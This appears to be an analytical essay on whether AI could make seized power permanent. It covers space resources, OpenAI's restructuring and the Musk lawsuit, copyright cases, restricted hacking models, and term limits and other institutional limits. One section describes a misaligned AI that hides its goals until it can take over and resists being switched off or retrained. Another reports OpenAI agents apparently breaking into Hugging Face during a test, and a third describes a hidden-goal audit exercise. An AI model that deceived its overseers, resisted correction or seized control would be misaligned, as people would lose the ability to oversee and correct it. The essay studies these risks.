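Unowned resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Russia's territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that land is largely why Russia is still powerful after two changes of regime. Space has far more resources to claim, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. A company or country that captured the rest first could build an economy much larger than any on Earth without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. Later arrivals would still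 have to escape Earth's gravity, while the leader would already have industry in space.

They think other stars might be even harder to take from whoever arrived first. An attacker would have to cross an enormous distance, and a defender could scatter dust that would destroy anything approaching at close to the speed of light. If defence is that easy, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. In the Hawk-Dove game, however, players stop respecting possession when the prize outweighs the harm of losing a fight. Few prizes are larger than this one, so rivals who saw what was happening might attack before the leader had built its defences.

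Taking an asteroid would be an unusual seizure because nobody owned it before. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines there. Anyone claiming a loss would have to argue that they had lost a fair share of something they never owned. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree on rules early, partly because other states are more likely to stop a seizure that clearly breaks the law, and can do so only while they are still strong enough.

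### When the holder is an AI

The holder could also be an AI system that nobody meant to put in charge. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that a very capable misaligned AI might prefer a world under its own control, and might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. They cite a large survey of AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

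An AI system that held such control itself would have few of the weaknesses that have brought down human holders. It would not age, and it might not need officers or taxpayers. It could still come into conflict with its own copies. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human mind might turn against each other because each would want its own happiness, and some AI systems might have the same problem.

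The AI would also face the commitment problem that the faction faced at the port. If it gave back control, it would have to trust people not to switch it off or retrain it, though they would have strong reasons to do either. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems with some legal freedoms might have less reason to deceive people and seize power, since they could pursue their goals openly. But those freedoms would also give a hostile AI a stronger starting position.

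Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count people as permanently disempowered only when they have no realistic way to regain their influence. By this definition, people can hand a great deal of authority to AI without being permanently disempowered. For example, a government that let AI run its ports would not meet the definition if it could replace the AI the following year.

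### Where the arguments could fail

One objection to the lock-in argument is that nobody may learn to align AI reliably. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's developers. It would need only human-level AI, could use slow and expensive methods because it had no competitors, and could accept systems whose values roughly matched its own. If alignment fails anyway, they think the likely result is rule by misaligned AI, so control would still be permanent, but AI would hold it. This leaves out the possibility that rulers would still depend on people because AI might be too unreliable for anyone to trust it with an army, yet not capable or determined enough to take over by itself.

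Rivals may also catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI might become the world's government. The project would have to progress very rapidly, for long enough, and without depending on outsiders. A private company would be the least likely to succeed, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. If a government led the project, other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making computer chips, unless it shared the AI.

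MacAskill answers that permanent control does not require a single winner, because several governments could each hold their own territory forever if defence is much easier than attack. The objection about rivals is therefore stronger against a permanent world ruler than against many permanent local rulers.

The reply about drifting values depends on the reply about rivals. An institution can protect its AI systems from dangerous ideas by refusing to learn new things, but it will fall behind unless it can stop everybody else from learning them. Similarly, slow and expensive alignment methods are practical only for a holder with no rivals to race against. If the premise that the holder is dominant fails, the other premises also become harder to defend.

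The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anything so complex could stay the same for so long. Each change to a large software system tends to make the next one harder, until the owners give up and start again. Hanson expects minds that keep learning for a long time to become rigid in much the same way. In a 1998 essay, he also described competition among space colonists, in which those who spread fastest crowd out the rest, whatever their founders valued.

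Finnveden and colleagues would answer that a system repeatedly reset to a fresh copy has no time to degrade. They also think that colonists who all start with the same stable goals could bring agreed rules for settling later differences. Resetting seems a good answer for a single system but a weaker one for an institution, because the records, machines and procedures around the fresh copy will have changed since it was stored, and it has to learn about all of them before it can do its job.

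Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises writers on gradual loss of control to AI for treating the public as onlookers. He wants them to state the social mechanisms involved, including those that counteract the loss of control. People who lose work or influence may organise against AI, and people whose jobs depend on it may organise to defend it. The United States, the European Union and China may diverge. He admits that the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect, but notes that many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better.

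Jedlička's criticism applies well to the 80,000 Hours story, in which hardly anybody fights back, although he was not writing about coups or lock-in. It weakens the lock-in argument less, because Finnveden and colleagues begin with an institution that is already dominant. Public resistance would matter most in the years before anyone became dominant, which their argument barely covers.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that every step towards a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. An experiment in which an AI hides its goals, for example, is not evidence that the AI could keep control of a country. If a scenario requires five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of happening, its overall chance is about 17%. But the steps may not be independent, since a successful coup makes it easier to control the news. There may also be several routes to the same result.

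### Whether a secure holder would give anything back

AGI might make the world so rich that whoever holds control would lose very little by sharing it. Suppose the faction's income from the port rose from 100 a year to 100,000. It could give away 99% and still have ten times its original income. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that leaders who saw such gains coming would care more about reaching them safely than about getting a slightly bigger share.

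The prospect of wealth from advanced AI might persuade a holder who mainly wants to live well to give up control, but not one who wants to build a temple at every star, because he has a use for all of them. Extra money would not reassure a holder who fears a trial either. Wealth also makes control easier to afford, since a rich ruler can pay for guards and surveillance without anyone going short. MacAskill points out that if people live much longer, a ruler who steps down gives up many more years of power.

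The faction at the port turned down a good offer because it doubted that the payments would continue, so money was not the main obstacle. AI might make promises of future payment more reliable. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement in a way both sides could check. With a treaty bot enforcing the payments, the faction could have accepted the offer and left.

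But the same technology could cut the faction's yearly risk of removal to almost zero, which would give it less reason to bargain. A claimant with no army and no labour or taxes to withhold would also have little to offer in return. Treaty bots would therefore help most while each side still had something the other wanted.

Until it was dominant, a rising holder would still need the acceptance of engineers, soldiers and other governments, because it would depend on them. It would therefore have good reason to look lawful, as the African juntas did when they promised elections. Finnveden and colleagues think that once it was dominant, it might not even censor people, because the rest of the population could not threaten it. Beetham saw the cost of coercion as a weakness of illegitimate rulers, but that cost would matter much less if watching a person cost $290 a year.

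The holder might gain acceptance anyway. MacAskill thinks a dictator with AGI would probably have the sincere support of his people, because he would have had them made to support him. Most new minds would be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. Such a regime would be thoroughly legitimate in Weber's sense. Beetham's test would not help much either, because it relies on shared beliefs that the ruler would have chosen.

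Longer lives would make illegitimate control harder to normalise, because claims to stolen things have usually faded as the people who remembered the theft died. If someone who had seized a port let everybody have the medicine that kept him alive, the harbour staff he had thrown out would still be alive three hundred years later and would remember whose port it had been.

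## Disputed control in the AI industry today

Nobody has yet used AI to seize a port or a country. The closest disputes so far are between AI companies and donors, regulators, and writers whose books the companies copied, and all of these parties still go to court. These disputes show how people argue over control of a valuable technology while it is new, but they are very weak evidence about whether AI makes seized power permanent. There are few of them, they are only a few years old, and nobody in them used force. In most of them, people also disagree about whether anyone did wrong.

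### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, with anything above the caps going to the nonprofit. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Critics objected that the charity would lose control of the company it had built.

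The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are everyone alive, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would stay in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying with the law and would continue to.

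The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI's recapitalization to proceed in October 2025, on conditions set out in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025).

| What the nonprofit kept | How it could lose or fail to use it |
|---|---|
| Sole power to appoint the company's directors, and power to remove them | It comes with a special class of share, which the nonprofit's board may give up |
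| A veto over changing the company's mission or selling the company | It depends on the same shares |
| A safety committee that can halt the release of a model | Its members have to be willing to defy the company |
| About 26% of the company, then worth $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the value rises enough | New investors dilute the stake |

The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. He can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the proposal. The memorandum gives him no veto, though he kept whatever legal powers he already had.

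The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a great deal of legal power over the company, but nearly the same people run both. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, would also sit on the company's board. A second director had to leave the company's board within a year. If the foundation wanted to overrule the company, most of its directors would therefore have to oppose a board they also sit on.

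Experts told CalMatters (2025) that there were many ways OpenAI's for-profit company could end up making the decisions. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That isn't quite fair, since the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days, by which time most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The people whose work made OpenAI valuable had de facto power over who ran it, even though the board had the formal right to choose.

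### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Opinions of the deal depend heavily on the baseline. The nonprofit did well compared with OpenAI's first proposal, but compared with the 2019 arrangement it gave up its claim to nearly all of the profit above the caps. The blogger thezvi judges the deal by what the nonprofit held before, and in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* likens it to a mugging in which the mugger demands all of someone's money and settles for half.

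An example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose investors' capped claims come to $1 trillion, and the company will be worth either $400 billion or $10 trillion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get nothing in the first case and $9 trillion in the second. A 26% stake would give it $104 billion or $2.6 trillion. On average, the old terms are worth more to the nonprofit than the stake if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is above about 1.6%.

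So anyone who takes OpenAI's talk of AGI seriously should think the caps were very valuable. However, the example assumes that the company would have done equally well under either set of terms. Investors might have refused to pay for enormous data centres if their profits were limited, and the nonprofit would then have kept a large share of a much smaller company. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser to examine the deal. Bonta agreed not to object partly because of OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit, which is not the same as a court finding.

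### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and later founded a rival, xAI. In the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in 2024, he sought $150 billion in damages, Sam Altman's removal and the reversal of the company's restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that his lawyer had dismissed the attorneys general's terms as a "hastily arranged deal" that could not make OpenAI's conduct lawful.

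On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

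Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in 2024, so the first claim was too late if he should have known what was happening by about 2021, and the second if he should have known by about 2022. He testified that he didn't grasp the full extent until 2023. OpenAI argued that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

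Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, notes that the verdict form told jurors to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises once they had decided that the claims were late. No court has therefore answered that question, and Musk, like the English lender who misses a deadline, lost his remedy because he was late. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and the verdict doesn't prevent them from acting if OpenAI breaks its terms.

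Musk said he would appeal but had not filed a notice of appeal by mid-August 2026. He had asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case, but the judge had not granted it. The remaining claims mostly concern competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by restricting investors from backing competitors. The judge has doubts about this because AI companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI has its own claims against Musk, and in July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle all the claims together (NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*).

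Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and another $15 billion that November at $1.25 trillion, without waiting for the outcome of the dispute, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027. Like the buyers of abbey land, each new shareholder would have a reason to oppose any attempt to undo the deal.

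OpenAI's foundation has a similar reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If only the two funding rounds of 2026 have diluted its 26% stake, it now owns about 22% of the company, worth about $275 billion. A foundation director who thought the company was straying from its mission would have to consider how much money for medical research a public quarrel might cost.

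The OpenAI Foundation awarded only about $41 million in grants in 2025, but that is a poor guide to its intentions because it had held its new stake for just two months. It has committed $25 billion to its first causes, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Even generous grants would not show whether the foundation controls the company. The best evidence of control would be a decision in which the foundation made the company give up something valuable.

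### Books and code copied to train models

AI developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, and some developers copied books without permission or payment. This differs from seizing a port because the authors still have their books. They say they have lost the right to decide who copies their work, and that they may lose sales to competing machine-written works. American developers rely mainly on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, especially when the copier makes something new that does not replace the original.

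| Case | Decision | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US, February 2025) | Copying legal summaries to build a rival research tool was not fair use | Ross, which had already closed, appealed |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, June 2025) | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, under a settlement |
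| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, June 2025) | Training was fair use on the evidence these authors had offered | Nothing for the training |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (England, November 2025) | An image model that stores no copies is not itself an infringing copy | Nothing under copyright |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany, November 2025) | A model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them | Stop the copying and pay damages, subject to appeal |

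The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for human-written ones, but the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely argued this.

Anthropic, the defendant in *Bartz*, had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In September 2025 a judge provisionally approved a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 482,000 of them, or roughly $3,100 per book before legal fees. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so in theory Anthropic had risked about $72 billion, and even a small chance of a bill that size gave it good reason to settle. Anthropic kept its models, and the payment was about 0.1 per cent of the $1.5 trillion at which investors were expected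 to value the company when it sold shares to the public, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

So the authors, much like the émigrés, got compensation rather than restitution. Deleting pirated files is easy, but nobody can simply remove one book from a model trained on millions. The surest remedy is to destroy the model and train another. In 2021 American regulators made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the facial-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures, and the New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles.

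However, Everalbum was small. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. A judge who ordered OpenAI to destroy the models behind ChatGPT would disrupt the work of many people who had copied nothing. The same order would have been much easier to give in 2022, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT.

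The English and German cases matter because they address whether a model contains copies of protected works. If it does, a court has grounds for acting against the model itself; otherwise, a copyright owner can complain only about the copying during training, which may have happened years ago in another country. The two courts considered different kinds of model, so their answers may be compatible.

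Other owners never get a decision on the main question. Anonymous programmers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub, a site where programmers share work. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not made clear enough that they were challenging the use of code as an input to AI. The court did not rule that such use is lawful, just as Musk's loss was not a ruling on OpenAI's promises.

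It is not yet clear whether training without payment or licensing will come to seem normal. Developers have copied so much that training without payment may look like the ordinary way to build a model, but some now buy licences. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. At the port, a merchant who signed a lease helped the faction by treating it as the owner. A developer that buys a licence from a publisher does something closer to the opposite, because it treats the publisher as the owner even though it may later claim it never needed permission.

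### Models that few people may use

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided a new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous for general release. The model could find weaknesses in software and exploit them with little human help. Anthropic gave it to a few customers and to its Project Glasswing partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems first. That September, OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

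Whatever one thinks of the training data, both companies built their models themselves and may lawfully decline to share them. These cases show how a valuable capability can become concentrated without any seizure, and for a reason that many critics of concentration would accept.

Suppose attackers will have an equally good model in six months, and a company with early access can repair a fifth of its remaining security weaknesses each month. When the attackers get their model, the company will have about 26% of its weaknesses left. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, the attackers could have started at once. But a hospital outside the early-access programme, or a foreign government that was not invited to join, will still have all of its weaknesses after six months.

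Nobody elected the people who choose the early partners for Anthropic's Mythos, and there are no agreed rules for making that choice. A company might choose its customers, or firms from its own country, and sincerely believe that their systems are the most important to protect. The early partners also gain a tool that could be used for attack, and exclusive access to superior AI could help a small group stage a coup. These worries are a reason for governments or another outside body to help decide who gets access and when the restriction ends, though they don't show that Anthropic should have released Mythos to everyone.

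So far, rivals seem to have limited how long such an advantage lasts. OpenAI had a model with dangerous hacking abilities within about half a year of Mythos. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, probably broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 before OpenAI contained them. Any control the agents seized therefore did not become entrenched.

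Who controls a developer matters more when the developer decides who gets its best models. According to KSL, Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on certain matters after its shares go on public sale, while an independent trust will elect most of the board. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders could not replace them all at once. This is entrenchment in Starr's neutral sense. Anthropic designed it openly, and buyers of its shares can read the terms before they buy.

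The arrangement should help a board turn down a profitable but dangerous contract, but it would equally protect a board with bad judgement. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when that benefit conflicts with profit. Delaware law lets only shareholders with large enough stakes sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so most of the people Anthropic promises to help cannot sue over such neglect.

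Computing power is concentrated too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China, though the data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Some of that spending is not for AI, and three of the four companies rent computers to other firms, including their rivals.

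Models that anyone can download and run are the main check on exclusive control. In September 2026 the best model on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored 58, while Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reported 46.3 for its best downloadable model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Developers have since begun withholding models as capable as Mythos, which makes the lag hard to measure because outsiders can't use those models. Even if open models caught up completely, a group with one rented machine could run only a few copies, while the owner of a large data centre could run hundreds of thousands.

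## How well limits on the duration of power have worked

People would worry less about a developer's lead in AI if the developer's control had to end on a fixed date. Governments have often put end dates on power, and have sometimes broken it up after it grew too large. In the port example, the government might have signed a ten-year lease with the faction it couldn't drive out. The lease would preserve the government's ownership as the baseline, since nobody could say it had given the port away. After ten years the faction's right to the docks would lapse even if the government did nothing, but the faction would still be armed and in control of them.

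### Presidents at the end of their terms

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term ended between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of these presidents tried to stay in power, and outside the strongest democracies about half did.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
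|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |

If a third of presidents tried to stay past their term limits and two-thirds of those succeeded, the limits failed in roughly a fifth of cases. They worked in fewer than the remaining four-fifths, because some presidents were tired or unpopular and would have left anyway.

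None of these presidents ignored the constitution, though an earlier study had found nine who did so between 1870 and 1993. Under a term limit, a president's time in office ends by default, so one who wants to stay needs other people to change the rule or exempt him from it. Courts rarely refused. Colombia's stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, but Versteeg and colleagues found no other national court that halted an attempt, and courts helped in 30% of the successful ones. Popular resistance stopped many more attempts, defeating 12 of the 15 amendments that failed, including one in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the parliament.

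Making term limits harder to change protects them less than one might expect. Rwanda required a three-quarters vote in both chambers and a referendum to change its limits, and Paul Kagame's supporters won the referendum with over 98% of the vote, so he may now stay in office until 2034. In Togo, a high threshold for amendments held up an effort to bring term limits back. Tunisia's 2014 constitution made its term limits impossible to amend, but a president can get around such a clause by replacing the whole constitution.

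Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after a term out of office. The risk is that they will govern through a stand-in, as Vladimir Putin did through Dmitry Medvedev. But four of the six presidents who tried this failed, so a ruler can lose control even by leaving office temporarily.

### Emergency powers

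About nine in ten national constitutions let a government take extra powers in an emergency, on the understanding that it will give them back. *Permanent Emergency*, an article on constitutional design, argues that these constitutions set out how an emergency begins but include too little about how it ends.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. The 115 include cases where a government declared an emergency improperly or broke the rules during one, as well as cases where it stayed past the deadline, so they don't measure how many emergencies became permanent. The count would also miss an emergency that a friendly parliament kept renewing lawfully. Egypt's emergency lasted from 1981 to 2012 with parliament's repeated approval.

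Autocracies broke constitutional rules on emergencies more often than democracies did. More surprisingly, emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Some governments may skip approval when it is difficult to get, so a stricter rule could lead to more recorded violations even if it also prevents some emergencies.

The pandemic was an exception to this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies during the pandemic, and that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. A government's good record in ordinary times may therefore not predict how it will act in a crisis.

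Constitutional rules on declaring emergencies seem to have some effect. Bjørnskov, in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, reports that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters if the constitution makes it easy. He found no such difference for emergencies over political turmoil, when a ruler is most likely to be protecting himself.

How well a time limit on emergency powers works also depends on who can renew them. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so the person who benefits from the powers can extend them alone. Presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution. In France, parliament decides whether to extend an emergency, and it extended the one declared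 after the Paris attacks of 2015 six times. That emergency ended in November 2017, but by then parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

### A surveillance law with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 702 of the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had one since 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. According to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), Congress passed Section 702 to codify key parts of a programme that George W. Bush's administration had already created. The law therefore helped normalise a disputed power, though its sunset clause also gave opponents a date on which to challenge it.

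Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics used the deadlines to seek changes, especially a rule requiring officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. In 2024 that proposal failed in the House of Representatives by a vote of 212 to 212.

In 2026 lawmakers could agree only on short extensions of Section 702, a US surveillance law, the last of them for 45 days (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026, *FISA*). The House then rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Shutt reported in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that this was the first Section 702 deadline Congress had missed in nearly two decades.

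The immediate cause of the lapse was a dispute over an appointment, not privacy. The parties had nearly agreed on an extension when Trump chose Bill Pulte, who had no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats withdrew their support. The agencies did not have to stop collecting after the lapse, because Congress had earlier allowed collection to continue until the supervising court's yearly authorisation ran out, which Shutt puts at March 2027.

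The agencies' dependence on Section 702 helps explain why Congress kept renewing it. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). A legislator who votes to let it expire risks being blamed for the next attack. Sunset clauses can still end a power that fewer people will defend. In March 2020, for instance, Congress let the FBI's power to demand business records under the Patriot Act lapse.

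### Breaking up companies

A company's control of an industry has no set end date, so it lasts until somebody ends it. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. By then, competitors had reduced the company's share of oil refining from about 90% to under two-thirds.

Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in the separate companies. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, kept about the same stake in its successors and became much richer as their share prices rose. The breakup order ended central control of the business but left him the fortune that this control had helped to build. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, he kept a good deal of de facto power.

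AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, held out longer. The government sued in 1974, but the company didn't give up its local networks to seven regional companies until January 1984. AT&T's shareholders again received the shares in the new companies. Rival long-distance companies grew and prices fell, but a judge had to supervise the settlement for 12 years.

After Congress replaced the settlement in 1996, the separated companies began to merge. One regional company bought two others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name, and added a fourth regional company the next year. These mergers did not restore the old monopoly, because customers could by then use rival mobile and cable networks. Changes in technology may have done as much as the court order to keep the telephone business open to competition.

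Both companies obeyed because the courts were stronger than they were. Letting the owners keep their shares probably helped too, since it gave them less reason to resist.

### Expiry dates for control of AI

Limits on power have worked when somebody other than the holder was strong enough to enforce them when they fell due. The main difficulty with using them for AI is that a holder could become much stronger between accepting a limit and reaching the deadline. Suppose other countries have a 90% chance of making an AI project honour its promises today, and the chance falls by a third each year as the project pulls ahead. Their chance of enforcing a promise would be 60% if it fell due in one year and 12% if it fell due in five.

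*How to Make the Future Better* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, for example 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted all laws to lapse after 19 years. On the numbers above, 20 years would be far too long for an AI project. MacAskill also suggests that the limit could be a set amount of computation, so that the deadline would come sooner if AI sped up. Somebody outside the project would then have to be able to measure the computation.

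MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and opened talks on permanent ones five years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. These countries probably had real influence in the later talks, because a global network needed ground stations in their territory. Countries that supply parts for making AI chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan, might have similar leverage over an AI project, but only while it still needed their parts for new chips.

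MacAskill would also restrict claims to resources in space, perhaps by requiring many countries to approve them. By default, a company would then have no right to an asteroid until it got permission. One version would take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. If the space economy doubled every six months after that and Earth's did not grow, the two would be equal in a little over three years. Governments would therefore need to have their means of enforcement ready before the rule took effect.

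### Rules and audits for AI systems

Other proposals are meant to prevent a seizure of power by limiting what AI systems will do for their owners. Forethought's earlier report on AI-enabled coups recommends training AI systems to follow the law, so that robot soldiers would refuse a president's order to arrest the legislature.

A law-following AI would be useful against an open coup, but the presidents who evaded their term limits mostly got the law changed or reinterpreted. Such an AI would have had no reason to refuse to work for Kagame after the referendum. It might also have helped a president in his position. The crowd that burned Burkina Faso's parliament was breaking the law, and robot police could have dispersed it and let the term-limit amendment go ahead.

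Developers can write rules that go further than the law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks, and to consider whether the power comes from a fair process and remains accountable. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, said in late 2025 that OpenAI would not allow people to use its models to erode participation in civic life.

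A model that followed Anthropic's rule might refuse to help with a rigged referendum that a court had approved. But people often disagree about what is legitimate, so much would depend on the model's judgement and on the company that trained it. The company can also rewrite its rules. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. But it argues that government oversight would be harder to remove, and that some leaders would not try to seize power without an easy opportunity.

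Published rules also offer no protection if someone has secretly trained a model to serve their own interests. Forethought wants auditors to examine models, training data and training code. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but not study its internal workings or training data.

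The exercise is encouraging about what auditors can do with full access, but a developer with something to hide would have good reason to refuse that access. The auditors were also tested on a goal that researchers had planted. A company chief with much better AI than the auditors had might hide a loyalty more carefully.

### Sharing access, and what else it spreads

Forethought also proposes giving several independent parties access to the most capable AI. Armed forces would buy from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. These measures address the enforcement problem more directly than an expiry date does, because they are meant to keep other people strong enough to resist at any time.

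Sharing AI can also spread dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each organisation that holds a copy has a 1% chance each year of misusing it or letting it be stolen. With twenty independent holders, the chance that at least one of them fails in a given year is about 18%. A single holder might still be more dangerous overall if its failure would be a coup that nobody could reverse.

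MacAskill faces the same problem when he discusses slowing AI development. A project far ahead of its rivals could pause without losing its lead, but it would concentrate great power in one organisation. He prefers a lead shared by several companies or by a coalition of democracies. Sharing the lead would make a takeover harder, though every partner would have to protect the models from theft.

If outsiders use an AI model through the developer's own computers, the developer can block requests about weapons, but it can also cut off anyone who opposes it. If outsiders have their own copies, the developer can't cut them off, but it also can't get a copy back from someone careless or hostile. Developers could partly solve this by sharing some abilities more widely than others. A court or an opposition party needs AI that can analyse budgets and spot an illegal military order, but not AI that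 can design a virus. Developers may not be able to separate these abilities reliably, since a model that is very good at science in general may be good at both.
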